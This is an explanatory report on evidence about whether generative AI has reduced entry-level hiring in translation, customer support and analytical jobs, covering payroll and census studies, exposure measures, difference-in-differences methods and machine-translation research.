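# Is AI Reducing Entry-Level Hiring in Translation, Customer Service and Analysis? The Evidence

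## How could AI reduce entry-level hiring, and how would it show in the data?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The most important kind for office work is the large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text and can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. OpenAI gave the public easy access to one in November 2022 with its chatbot ChatGPT, and competitors such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini followed. Since then, economists have been asking whether employers hire fewer beginners when they can give written work to software. Translation, customer support and analysis are natural places to look, because beginners in these jobs spend much of their time turning one set of words or figures into another.

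### What beginners do, and what a language model can do

A new translator typically starts on routine documents such as manuals, product descriptions and standard letters. A new support agent answers simple questions, such as where a parcel is, how to reset a password or whether a refund has gone through. A junior analyst cleans data, fills in spreadsheets and writes first drafts for a senior colleague to correct. In all three jobs, the material is already digital, the rules are mostly written down, and someone more experienced can check the result.

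Translation is the clearest case. Anthropic (2026) rated conversations with Claude by how much the AI had to decide for itself. Translations, like calculations and question-and-answer exchanges, scored near the bottom, since the source text largely determines the translation. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, counts processing and analysing records as a significant part of a financial analyst's job.

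Senior staff also read and write for a living, so task overlap alone does not explain why AI would hurt beginners more. The usual explanation is that the two groups rely on different kinds of knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) distinguishes codifiable knowledge, the explicit rules and procedures that pass easily through manuals, books and databases, from tacit knowledge, the intuitive skill that people cannot put precisely into words. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives the example of a caseworker who learns over time which clients need closer follow-up. Language models learn from text, so they should be good at whatever people have written down. A new graduate has textbook knowledge but little practice, and therefore competes directly with the software. An experienced worker has tacit knowledge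 that the software lacks, and benefits when it does the textbook part quickly.

Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, explains the same idea in terms of what counts as expertise in each job. Tasks that draw on codified knowledge are the expert part of a beginner's work but the inexpert part of a veteran's. Software that takes over these tasks therefore replaces the skills employers were paying beginners for, while relieving veterans of routine work.

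Evidence for this hypothesis is still thin. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an analysis of American payroll records, scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score combined the formal education a job requires with content such as mathematics, law and data analysis. The tacit score combined required work experience and on-the-job training with activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Employment grew more slowly among entry-level workers in occupations heavy in codified knowledge, and faster among mid-career and senior workers in occupations heavy in tacit knowledge. When the researchers controlled for the share of each occupation's workers who have degrees, the tacit pattern held but the codified pattern was no longer statistically significant. This weakens the evidence for the half of the hypothesis about beginners, because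 a score based largely on required education would also pick up anything else that hurt graduate jobs in the same years.

AI could also plausibly increase entry-level hiring. If a tool suggests the reply that an experienced colleague would give, a newcomer can perform almost at that colleague's level within weeks. Beginners then become better value, and an employer might want more of them. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) discuss both this prediction and the opposite one. They note, among other findings, that adoption of the coding assistant Copilot has been associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The economists Freund and Mann, whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes, estimated that if software processed and analysed all records, average wages would rise in occupations that do a lot of this work, because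 people would have more time for the rest of their job. Whether juniors would share in that gain presumably depends on how much other work their jobs include.

The effect on entry-level hiring therefore depends largely on how an employer uses AI. A support firm can show an agent an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. This is complementary use, because it makes the agent more productive. The firm can instead let a chatbot deal with the customer alone, which is automation.

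### A support desk with 100 agents

Automation need not shrink a workforce. Suppose a support desk employs 100 agents and AI cuts the labour needed for each customer contact by 20%. If the number of contacts stays the same, 80 agents can do the work. The loss of the other 20 jobs is the displacement effect. But each contact now costs less to handle. If the desk sells its services to other companies, has no costs except wages, and passes on the whole saving, its price also falls by 20%. Some clients will then buy phone or chat support where they used to offer only a help page, and the extra contacts need agents. Economists call this added demand for labour the scale effect.

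The balance between the two effects depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. If this elasticity, e, is constant and the price falls to 0.8 of its old level, the number of contacts is multiplied by 0.8^(−e). Each contact needs 0.8 of the old labour, so the desk needs 100 × 0.8^(1−e) agents. Suppose also that 30 agents leave every year for their own reasons.

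| Demand elasticity | Contacts (100 before AI) | Agents needed | Hires in a year when 30 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 | 19 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 | 55 |

If the elasticity is below 1, the desk shrinks, and if it is above 1, the same labour-saving tool creates jobs. The top row also covers a desk that keeps the saving as profit, since its price never falls. The scale effect may well be weaker for an in-house desk, such as a retailer's own, because it has no price to cut and shoppers are unlikely to complain more often just because complaints are cheaper to answer.

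The last column shows why economists look at hiring before layoffs. At an elasticity of 0.5, the desk needs 89 agents, 11 fewer than before, and it can get there without dismissing anyone by hiring 19 people instead of 30. The workforce falls by 11%, but hiring falls by more than a third. If 40 of the original agents were aged 22 to 25 and the desk recruits only from that age group, the group shrinks by more than a quarter while older agents are unaffected.

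The slump in hiring is also brief if the technology improves only once. If agents keep leaving at the same rate, about 27 of the 89 leave in the second year and the desk hires about 27 replacements. Hiring that stays low for several years would therefore need a further explanation. The tools might keep getting better, employers might adopt them one after another, or something else might be holding recruitment down.

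Ide adds that beginners do routine work partly in exchange for learning tacit skills beside experts, because they cannot borrow against future earnings to buy that access. Software that does the routine work makes what beginners offer in this exchange less valuable. In Ide's model, the software can also save experts time on supervision, so that each expert runs a larger operation with more novices. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Total entry-level employment could even hold steady while more novices learn from weaker mentors, a loss that would not show up in job counts.

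### Stocks, flows and vacancies

The desk's 100 agents are an employment stock, the number of people in a job at a given date. Two flows change it, hires (the people an employer takes on) and separations (the people who quit, retire or lose their jobs). For a whole workforce, the stock at the end of a quarter equals the stock at the beginning plus hires minus separations. Meng and Chen point out that an age group's stock also changes as people get older, because someone who turns 26 leaves the 22-to-25 group without leaving a job.

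The same fall in employment can result from an employer freezing recruitment, leaving posts empty as people depart, or dismissing staff. A freeze affects people outside the firm, while a dismissal affects someone whose career has already begun. Data on hires and separations can distinguish these cases, but the results depend on how hires and separations are defined. Meng and Chen show that a person who starts and leaves within the same quarter is counted in all hires and all separations but never appears on the quarter-end roster. Two researchers using the same records can therefore attribute different shares of a decline in employment to hiring, depending on whether they count such people.

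A vacancy is a job that an employer says it wants to fill, and researchers usually count vacancies from online advertisements. These counts are quick and detailed, but they record employers' intentions, which generative AI may have changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that it can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

Nor does any official register list "entry-level workers". Researchers rely on one of three stand-ins.

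Studies most commonly identify entry-level workers by age, often 22 to 25, as in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Payroll firms and governments record age reliably, but a 25-year-old may have been in the job for four years, and a 40-year-old career-changer on a first translation contract is not counted. Meng and Chen warn that age alone cannot separate people getting their first job from young people already in one.

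Seniority is a property of the job, and researchers or data companies usually infer it from the job title. It comes closer to what employers mean by a junior role, but using it means trusting the titles.

The third measure is experience. Surveys rarely record it directly, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues use potential experience, the years since a person left school, which counts time out of work as experience. The choice of measure can matter a good deal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with another team about how much of the weakness in junior hiring is due to remote work, and they list as a possible reason that one team used age and the other seniority.

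### Which jobs are exposed?

Most employment studies compare the occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed, rather than observing AI in workplaces. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already being used for. The two main exposure rankings both use O*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked human raters and GPT-4 to judge how exposed each O*NET task is to language models. A task is directly exposed if a person with access to ChatGPT or a similar tool could do it in half the time or less with no loss of quality. A second category covers tasks that would meet this standard only with extra software built around the model. The version of the score that most later studies use gives direct exposure full weight and the second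 category half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three directly exposed and four that need extra software, would score 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5.

Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 66% of labels under this weighting. Treating all tasks as equally important produced some odd results, including a fairly high score for barbers. Most importantly for hiring, the researchers did not try to separate tasks in which AI would assist a worker from tasks in which it would replace one.

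The Anthropic Economic Index measures observed use of Claude for each occupation by matching samples of conversations to the O*NET tasks they most resemble. It also classes conversations as automation, in which the user hands the task over, or augmentation (complementary use), in which the user and Claude work on it together. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) put augmentation at 52% of conversations on its consumer site and automation at 45%. Automation had been more common in the previous report, and Anthropic had also changed the product's features in the meantime.

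Data on observed use come from one company's customers and can be badly misleading about a particular trade. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) found that translators' and interpreters' tasks made up only 0.71% of Claude usage, and most of that was review and support work. Documents that an agency runs through a dedicated translation engine don't appear in those figures. Usage data can also overstate professional use. Anthropic's June report classed only 42% of the conversations that produced a translation as work, and personal translations, such as a relative's letter, tell us little about the profession.

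Some studies use a hybrid measure, which counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people actually use Claude for it. Both the hybrid and the original rating give some tasks half weight, but Meng and Chen explain that this marks complementary use in the hybrid and a need for extra software in the original. Agreement between the two scores is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the hybrid counts only tasks that the original rated feasible.

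Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, defends the exposure rankings, arguing that the 2023 ratings correlate very closely with later use of Microsoft's Copilot and predict changes in employment. The correlation with use is good evidence that the raters judged the technology well. The employment argument is weaker, because Eloundou and colleagues also found that better-paid occupations tend to score higher, and many things besides AI have affected well-paid desk jobs since 2022. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, simulated workers using a chatbot and concluded that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations. However, Claude usage was low for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Wan and colleagues add that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor displacement.

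Neither ranking shows which employers have adopted AI. Both give one score to a whole occupation, so a trainee translator and a partner in a translation firm get the same exposure score. Any claim that beginners are more at risk has to be based on the employment records.

### Comparing the changes

Suppose employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI falls from 100 to 95 over three years. AI could have caused the fall, but so could a weak economy. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 105 over the same period, the exposed group did 10 points worse. This calculation is called a difference-in-differences, and nearly every study uses some version of it. It measures the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

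Researchers usually compare hiring before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT became available to anyone with an internet connection. Few employers could have planned for its release. Adoption then took time, so any effect on hiring should build gradually rather than appear as a sudden drop. A decline after that date could also reflect interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

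The standard check is to look for a pre-trend, a gap that was already opening before the event. If exposed occupations had been losing 3 points a year against the others before ChatGPT existed, the same trend would account for 9 of the 10 points three years later. Researchers often repeat the comparison for every month or year in the data, which is called an event study, and look for a flat line before November 2022. They may also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with a false event date and should find no effect.

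Levy Yeyati and colleagues applied these steps to the codified-knowledge hypothesis, using US survey data on earnings from 2018 to June 2026. They compared how much an extra year of schooling or experience adds to pay in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations. In the most exposed occupations, a year of schooling had added about 7.5 log points (roughly 7.5%) to pay. After ChatGPT's release, that return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the comparison group. The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into working life, did not change detectably at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five. The event-study line for schooling was flat before the release, and a placebo test at the start of the pandemic showed no effect.

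This fits the idea that book learning has become less scarce and early practical experience more so, and it also suggests that experienced workers' knowledge can go out of date. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because earnings surveys cover only people who have jobs. If employers have become choosier about beginners, the pay of those they hired could change for that reason alone.

A clean pre-trend also doesn't establish how many jobs have been lost. The invented figures above would be the same if five young people had taken jobs in a less exposed occupation instead of an exposed one. Employment would fall from 100 to 95 in the exposed group and rise from 100 to 105 in the less exposed group, producing a 10-point gap with no change in total employment.

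Many studies also compare young workers with older workers in the same occupations. If demand for a whole occupation has collapsed, its older workers should be affected too, so subtracting the change among them removes much of that shock. Meng and Chen caution that the result is purely relative, so the gap can widen because older workers gained while young workers saw no change. Older workers are also an imperfect comparison group, as the support desk example shows. An employer that stops hiring because credit is expensive will also end up with fewer people in their early twenties and about as many in their forties, even if it has never used AI.

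## How has employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations changed?

Household surveys are too small to track young workers in a single occupation. The US government's monthly Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households, and in any month these include only 30 to 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25. Estimates for such small groups often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. They published the paper in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026, adding data up to June 2026.

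### The ADP payroll panel

The main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month, all at firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Because the firms stay the same, changes in ADP's client list cannot be mistaken for changes in employment, but the sample leaves out businesses that opened or closed during those years. It also leaves out freelancers, who are not on anyone's payroll.

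ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort into fifths by their exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and software developers. Financial analysts and lawyers are in the next fifth, and warehouse labourers, cleaners and home health aides are in the least exposed. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists interpreters and translators among the most exposed occupations. However, they are not among the 50 largest occupations in ADP's most exposed fifth, so changes in their employment barely affect the results.

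Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. Where possible, the researchers fill a gap with the same worker's title from an earlier month, or from a later month if there is no earlier title, and they exclude anyone they still cannot classify. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in June 2026 was 12% below its November 2022 level with the gaps filled and 8% below without filling them. Employment in the least exposed occupations grew either way.

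### A 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25

The revised study finds no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers, and the gap has widened. It comes from hiring, is largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and shows up in the number of jobs but hardly at all in base pay.

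Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

About half of this shortfall is an actual fall in employment and the rest is growth that did not happen, so it does not mean that one young worker in five has lost a job. The figure also depends on the assumption that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10%. Assuming no growth instead gives a shortfall of 11%. The shortfall can also include young people who took less exposed jobs.

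Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell much less, by 2%. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of the age group in the sample in November 2022, so their 11% decline lowered the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in the other three fifths offset about 4 of those points. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period, with the largest increase, 11%, among workers aged 35 to 40.

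The pattern extends beyond one or two large occupations. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed fifth of occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed fifth. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth also fell by 10% to 13% when exposure was measured in five other ways.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment growth in the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations within each age group. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. The difference was about 5 points for those aged 26 to 30 and no more than about 3 points in either direction for older groups. Only the figure for the youngest group was statistically significant. Whatever has slowed employment growth in exposed occupations since 2022 has had little effect on workers already established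 in them.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

The headline figures in earlier versions of the study were a relative decline of 13% in data up to July 2025 and 16% in data up to September 2025. Both measure something different from the new 19% figure, so the three together don't show a steady decline.

In their November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues described the 16% as a decline after "controlling for firm-level shocks". They estimated it with a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. Suppose a company loses a big contract for reasons unrelated to AI and ends up with 10% fewer young receptionists and 10% fewer young warehouse workers. Because both groups shrank equally, the company adds nothing to the estimated gap between more and less exposed jobs.

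The 19% figure is not adjusted in this way. It adds up young workers across all firms, so it also reflects differences in growth between firms. If software companies grew more slowly than hospitals, that difference would affect the 19% but not the regression. The two also use different comparison groups, since the regression compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed, while the 19% compares the top two fifths with the bottom three. Chandar's July 2026 slides give a separate 19% figure, which is how much more slowly employment of young workers grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed up to April 2026.

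Measured the same way, the shortfall grew from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% eleven months later.

The within-firm estimate for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations has become weaker. In the August 2025 release, their relative decline in employment was 11.7 log points (a little over 11%). With the same sample rules, the new data give a decline of 5.3 log points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimated decline grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and remained significant. Looser rules, which let in more small firms, gave significant declines of 6.8 log points for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 for the second. The researchers had improved how they match job titles to occupations between the two estimates, and they found that the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to these changes.

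Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, accept that there are legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. Shocks to individual companies are an obvious rival explanation, and the estimated gap is well under 19% once they are removed. A simple AI explanation would also predict the largest gap where exposure is highest, which is no longer the case, although the margins of error are wide enough that the order of the top two fifths could be due to chance. Some of the remaining difference may still be due to AI, since AI could also slow the growth of whole firms that do mostly exposed work.

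### Fewer hires, not more departures

In the ADP data, a hire is a worker who appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation is a worker who disappears from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added up hires and separations over twelve months and divided each total by the group's headcount at the start of that period.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen at every age and at both ends of the exposure ranking. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing beginners because of AI, separations should have fallen less in the most exposed fifth. The hiring rate, however, fell further in exposed occupations, and that gap opened after 2022. Neither the number of workers leaving the age group by turning 26 nor the number moving to less exposed occupations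 changed enough to matter.

The support desk in the earlier example would shrink this way, but so would an employer facing expensive credit. When fewer people quit, employers have fewer posts to refill, so part of the fall in hiring may reflect staff staying in their jobs.

A general hiring slowdown could also hurt exposed occupations more because more of their jobs require a degree. People in these occupations are therefore more likely to start work at 22 or later, and employment at that age depends heavily on new hires. If this were the whole explanation, the gap should largely disappear in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, but the researchers found a similar gap in both. They also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, which is some evidence that reduced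 hiring is not the only cause.

### Automation use and complementary use

If AI is behind the gap, the gap should be larger in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI (automation) than where they work on tasks with it (complementary use). To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index's classification of Claude conversations. For each age group, they ran a single regression of employment growth on an occupation's automation use, complementary use and overall volume of Claude use. They expressed each result per standard deviation, a measure of how far occupations typically are from the average.

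| Age group | Change in employment per standard deviation of automation use | Change per standard deviation of complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (not significant) |
| 31–34 | −1.7% (not significant) | +1.4% (not significant) |
| 35–40 | −1.4% (not significant) | +0.4% (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
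| 50 and over | −0.6% (not significant) | +1.5% (weakly significant) |

An occupation one standard deviation above average in automation use therefore had employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds about 10 points lower than an otherwise similar occupation. The association weakens steadily with age. Overall Claude use had no significant association with young workers' employment once the regression controlled for type of use. The table uses data Anthropic released in March 2025. With data released from September 2025 to April 2026, the figure for the youngest group was −8.4% per standard deviation.

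This is the strongest evidence in the study that AI is involved. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would affect occupations more when workers delegate tasks to a chatbot than when they consult it. But employers could often outsource the same work that a person can delegate to Claude in one piece, and the regression cannot separate the effect of AI from that of outsourcing.

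The evidence about complementary use is weaker. Occupations with the lowest complementary shares account for almost no Claude conversations, so ranking occupations by that share partly separates those that use AI from those that don't. The researchers got similar results after dropping occupations with little Claude use. But young workers' employment followed no clear order across levels of complementary use in either the March 2025 data or the later releases.

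In the states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lowest use. Employment in this group fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but only 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. An AI effect would produce this pattern, but so would a slump in the technology industry, because states with heavy Claude use probably have large technology industries. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI caused the decline.

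### Government records of hiring

ADP's data cover only employers that chose to buy its services, so it is useful to check the result against records that do not depend on that choice. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, Lee Tucker used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the bureau compiles from linked employer and worker records. These statistics do not give occupations, so Tucker scored each combination of industry and state for AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24. After statistical adjustment, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

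Hires of young workers fell immediately after the release and stayed low, which Tucker identifies as the main cause of the fall in employment. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered. It could recover while hires stayed low because it is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, which had also fallen.

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young workers, and each quarter a fifth of them leave and employers hire 200 replacements. Employers then cut hiring by 12%, to 176 a quarter, and keep it there. In the first quarter, the hiring rate drops from 20% to 17.6%, and because 200 people leave and only 176 arrive, the workforce shrinks to 976. With a smaller workforce, fewer people leave the next quarter, so it shrinks a little more slowly.

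| Quarter | Young workers at start | Hires | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 176 | 17.6% |
| 5 | 929 | 176 | 18.9% |
| 11 | 893 | 176 | 19.7% |

After ten quarters the hiring rate is almost back to normal, but employers have not made up any of the lost hires. Employment is 11% lower and will settle at 880. A recovery in the hiring rate can therefore mean that the workforce has finished adjusting to its smaller size, not that opportunities for beginners have recovered.

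The finding supports the ADP result on its most important point, the role of hiring, using different data and a different measure of exposure. Tucker also found the link between exposure and reduced early-career hiring across most sectors, even though a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth. Measuring exposure by industry is imprecise, however, because a young cleaner at a software company counts as highly exposed while a young accountant at a building firm may not.

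The timing does not fit neatly with an AI explanation, because an effect through adoption should have built up gradually. Employers may have cut back on hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else may have happened at about the same time. Tucker also found signs that some trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic. However, hiring of young workers to replace people who had left fell abruptly at the time of the release compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries, which a slow-moving trend would not explain.

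*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a second Census Bureau paper, groups graduates by what they studied instead of where they work. It finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates of the college majors most exposed to AI. Students choose a major before they look for a job, so this measure has the advantage of including people who were not hired into an exposed occupation.

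### Does the ADP sample represent the country?

ADP's panel over-represents manufacturing, wholesale trade and large firms, and includes few firms with under ten employees. Occupations with high AI exposure also make up a larger share of the panel than of the national workforce. Total employment in the panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in official US payroll figures. Firms that survive for five and a half years are likely to be healthier than average. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment fell by 3.7%, but young workers in exposed occupations still fell behind.

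The best available check is the American Community Survey, a much larger government household survey that is published with a lag and was available only through 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP data grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth (−0.132). In the survey, the gap was about 2 points (−0.022), with a margin of error that includes zero. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, gave −0.019, so part-time and self-employed workers do not explain the difference between the two sources.

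The gap between the two sources is much larger in some sectors than in others. The table shows this gap in percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25, counting only full-time employees in the survey.

| Sector | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP | Exposure gap, survey | Exposure gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
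| Goods-producing industries | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The survey and the ADP data nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where many junior analysts work. In the survey, young workers' employment fell by 8% in the sector's most exposed jobs and rose by 13% in its least exposed jobs. In the ADP data, it fell by 6% and rose by 17%. Most of the gap of more than 20 points therefore comes from growth in the least exposed jobs, which the survey measures imprecisely.

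ADP also has too many young workers in this sector and too few in education, health and public administration, but this imbalance explains little of its disagreement with the survey. Weighting ADP's sector gaps by each sector's share of young workers nationally would shrink the overall gap only from about 13 points to about 11, according to a rough calculation that averages the sector gaps directly. Most of the disagreement is within sectors, above all in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones.

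Part of the reason may be the survey's weights, which scale its respondents up to the whole population. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration in the 2024 survey, which altered the weights, and it advises against comparing population totals across years. In education, health and public administration, young workers' employment in the least exposed jobs fell by 12% with the published weights, although the number of respondents in those jobs rose by 5%. Using respondent counts throughout widens the overall gap among full-time employees from −0.019 to −0.042, which is still only about a third of the ADP figure.

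The remaining difference could mean that beginners whom established firms no longer hire are finding similar jobs in new or smaller businesses outside the ADP panel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility, although they cite research suggesting that start-ups built around AI employ more senior staff than other start-ups. They conclude that the direction of the gap matches the national data but its size appears specific to the ADP sample. Nationally, 19% is therefore better read as an upper-end figure than as a central estimate. However, the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the ADP gap between the most and least exposed fifths had grown from 13 points to about 20 by mid-2026, so the national gap may also have widened.

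Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. But unemployment figures reveal little about entry-level hiring in these occupations, because a graduate who settles for a job in a shop counts as employed.

### Local industries where employment rose

The economists Makridis and Johnston report in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that AI exposure was associated with more jobs in their own working paper. They used 2017 to 2024 data from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a government count that covers over 95% of US employers. The census doesn't record workers' ages or occupations, so they estimated exposure from each industry's mix of occupations in each state before the pandemic. For example, the oil industry employs a different mix of programmers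 and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma, so AI could affect it differently in the two states.

The method removes the effects of anything that hits a whole state in a given year, such as a state tax change, and anything that hits an industry nationwide, such as the oil price. It then tests whether, for example, Texan oil companies did better than their state and industry would separately predict. By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 3.9% more employment and roughly 10% more output. In a later essay, Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Johnston put the output gain at about 7% and the employment gain at about 4%.

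These results cover workers of all ages, so they are compatible with a decline for beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. Suppose a local industry has 1,000 employees, 80 of them in that age group. If the number of young workers falls to 65 and the number of other employees grows by 6% to 975, total employment rises by 4% even though almost a fifth of the young workers' jobs have gone.

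The design can also miss losses that occur everywhere at once. If call centres in all 50 states cut recruitment by the same proportion, the method removes the fall as part of a nationwide industry trend. The government count includes new firms, which ADP's fixed panel leaves out. If exposed industries attract start-ups, those jobs will appear in only one of the studies. Makridis and Johnston favour this explanation and found the employment gains mainly in states where workers change jobs often.

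Tucker used the Census Bureau's hiring records and, like Makridis and Johnston, analyzed government data by industry and state, but found that employment fell among young workers. The disagreement is therefore more likely to come from the workers' ages than from which firms are in ADP's data. However, Tucker compared exposed industries with less exposed ones, while Makridis and Johnston compared the same industry across states, which could also contribute to the disagreement.

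Their gains also began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the marketing-copy generator Jasper, but by the usual standard it is a pre-trend. The pandemic boom in office and technology work is at least as plausible a cause, and it would have favoured the same local industries.

Their results resemble the ADP findings on one point. Employment rose by about 4% where exposure meant that AI could raise a worker's productivity, and did not change significantly where it meant that AI could do the task alone. Johnston has since become less confident that beginners are unaffected. In *The Bottom Rung*, Johnston describes first suspecting that ADP's sample of stable firms missed young people hired by new firms, then doubting this when a study of résumés from about 285,000 firms also found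 junior employment falling because firms hired less.

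## Has machine translation reduced work for translators?

Translators were competing with usable machine translation well before ChatGPT. Google launched Google Translate in 2006, using statistical patterns in existing human translations. It released a mobile app in 2010, and in 2016 it began switching the service to neural networks, which language models also use. Researchers can therefore study several separate improvements over more than fifteen years, whereas studies of most other office jobs have only one starting date.

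The profession grew for much of that period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 49.4% more jobs for interpreters and translators in 2018 than in 2008, an increase that Michigan Public (2024) attributed largely to globalisation. The OECD found that US employment of language professionals had almost tripled in 20 years. Machine translation could still have reduced work for translators if the profession would have grown faster without it.

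### Google Translate use in 695 local job markets

In a 2025 study, Oxford University researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate how much growth in translator employment machine translation had prevented. They divided the United States into 695 local labour markets, areas in which most people both live and work. They used online searches for Google Translate to estimate how much people in each area used it after the app came out in 2010, then compared this with the change in the area's translator employment.

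Everyone with an internet connection could use Google Translate, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey had no unaffected area to use as a comparison group. Instead, they compared areas with heavier and lighter use. They found that the number of translators grew more slowly where use was higher, as expected if machine translation replaces translators. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research, puts the effect at about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1% increase in use. With a 1% increase, employment that would otherwise have grown by 10% would have grown by 9.3%.

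Frey estimates that, across the country, this added up to about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would have been without widespread machine translation. Spread evenly, that is roughly 2,150 jobs a year, or about three a year in each local market. Losses on this scale don't require layoffs, because agencies can hire fewer people, as the support desk did in the earlier example. The people who lose out are mostly those who would have joined the profession, although the estimate doesn't measure how many of them would have been beginners.

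Slower growth in translator employment where Google Translate is popular could also have other causes. For example, people may use the app because their town has few translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that phone companies brought mobile internet to some areas early for engineering reasons unrelated to translation, so people there started using the app sooner. A researcher could predict each area's use of the app from the timing of mobile internet alone, then check whether translator employment grew more slowly where predicted use was higher. A local shortage of translators could not produce that result because it would not affect the prediction.

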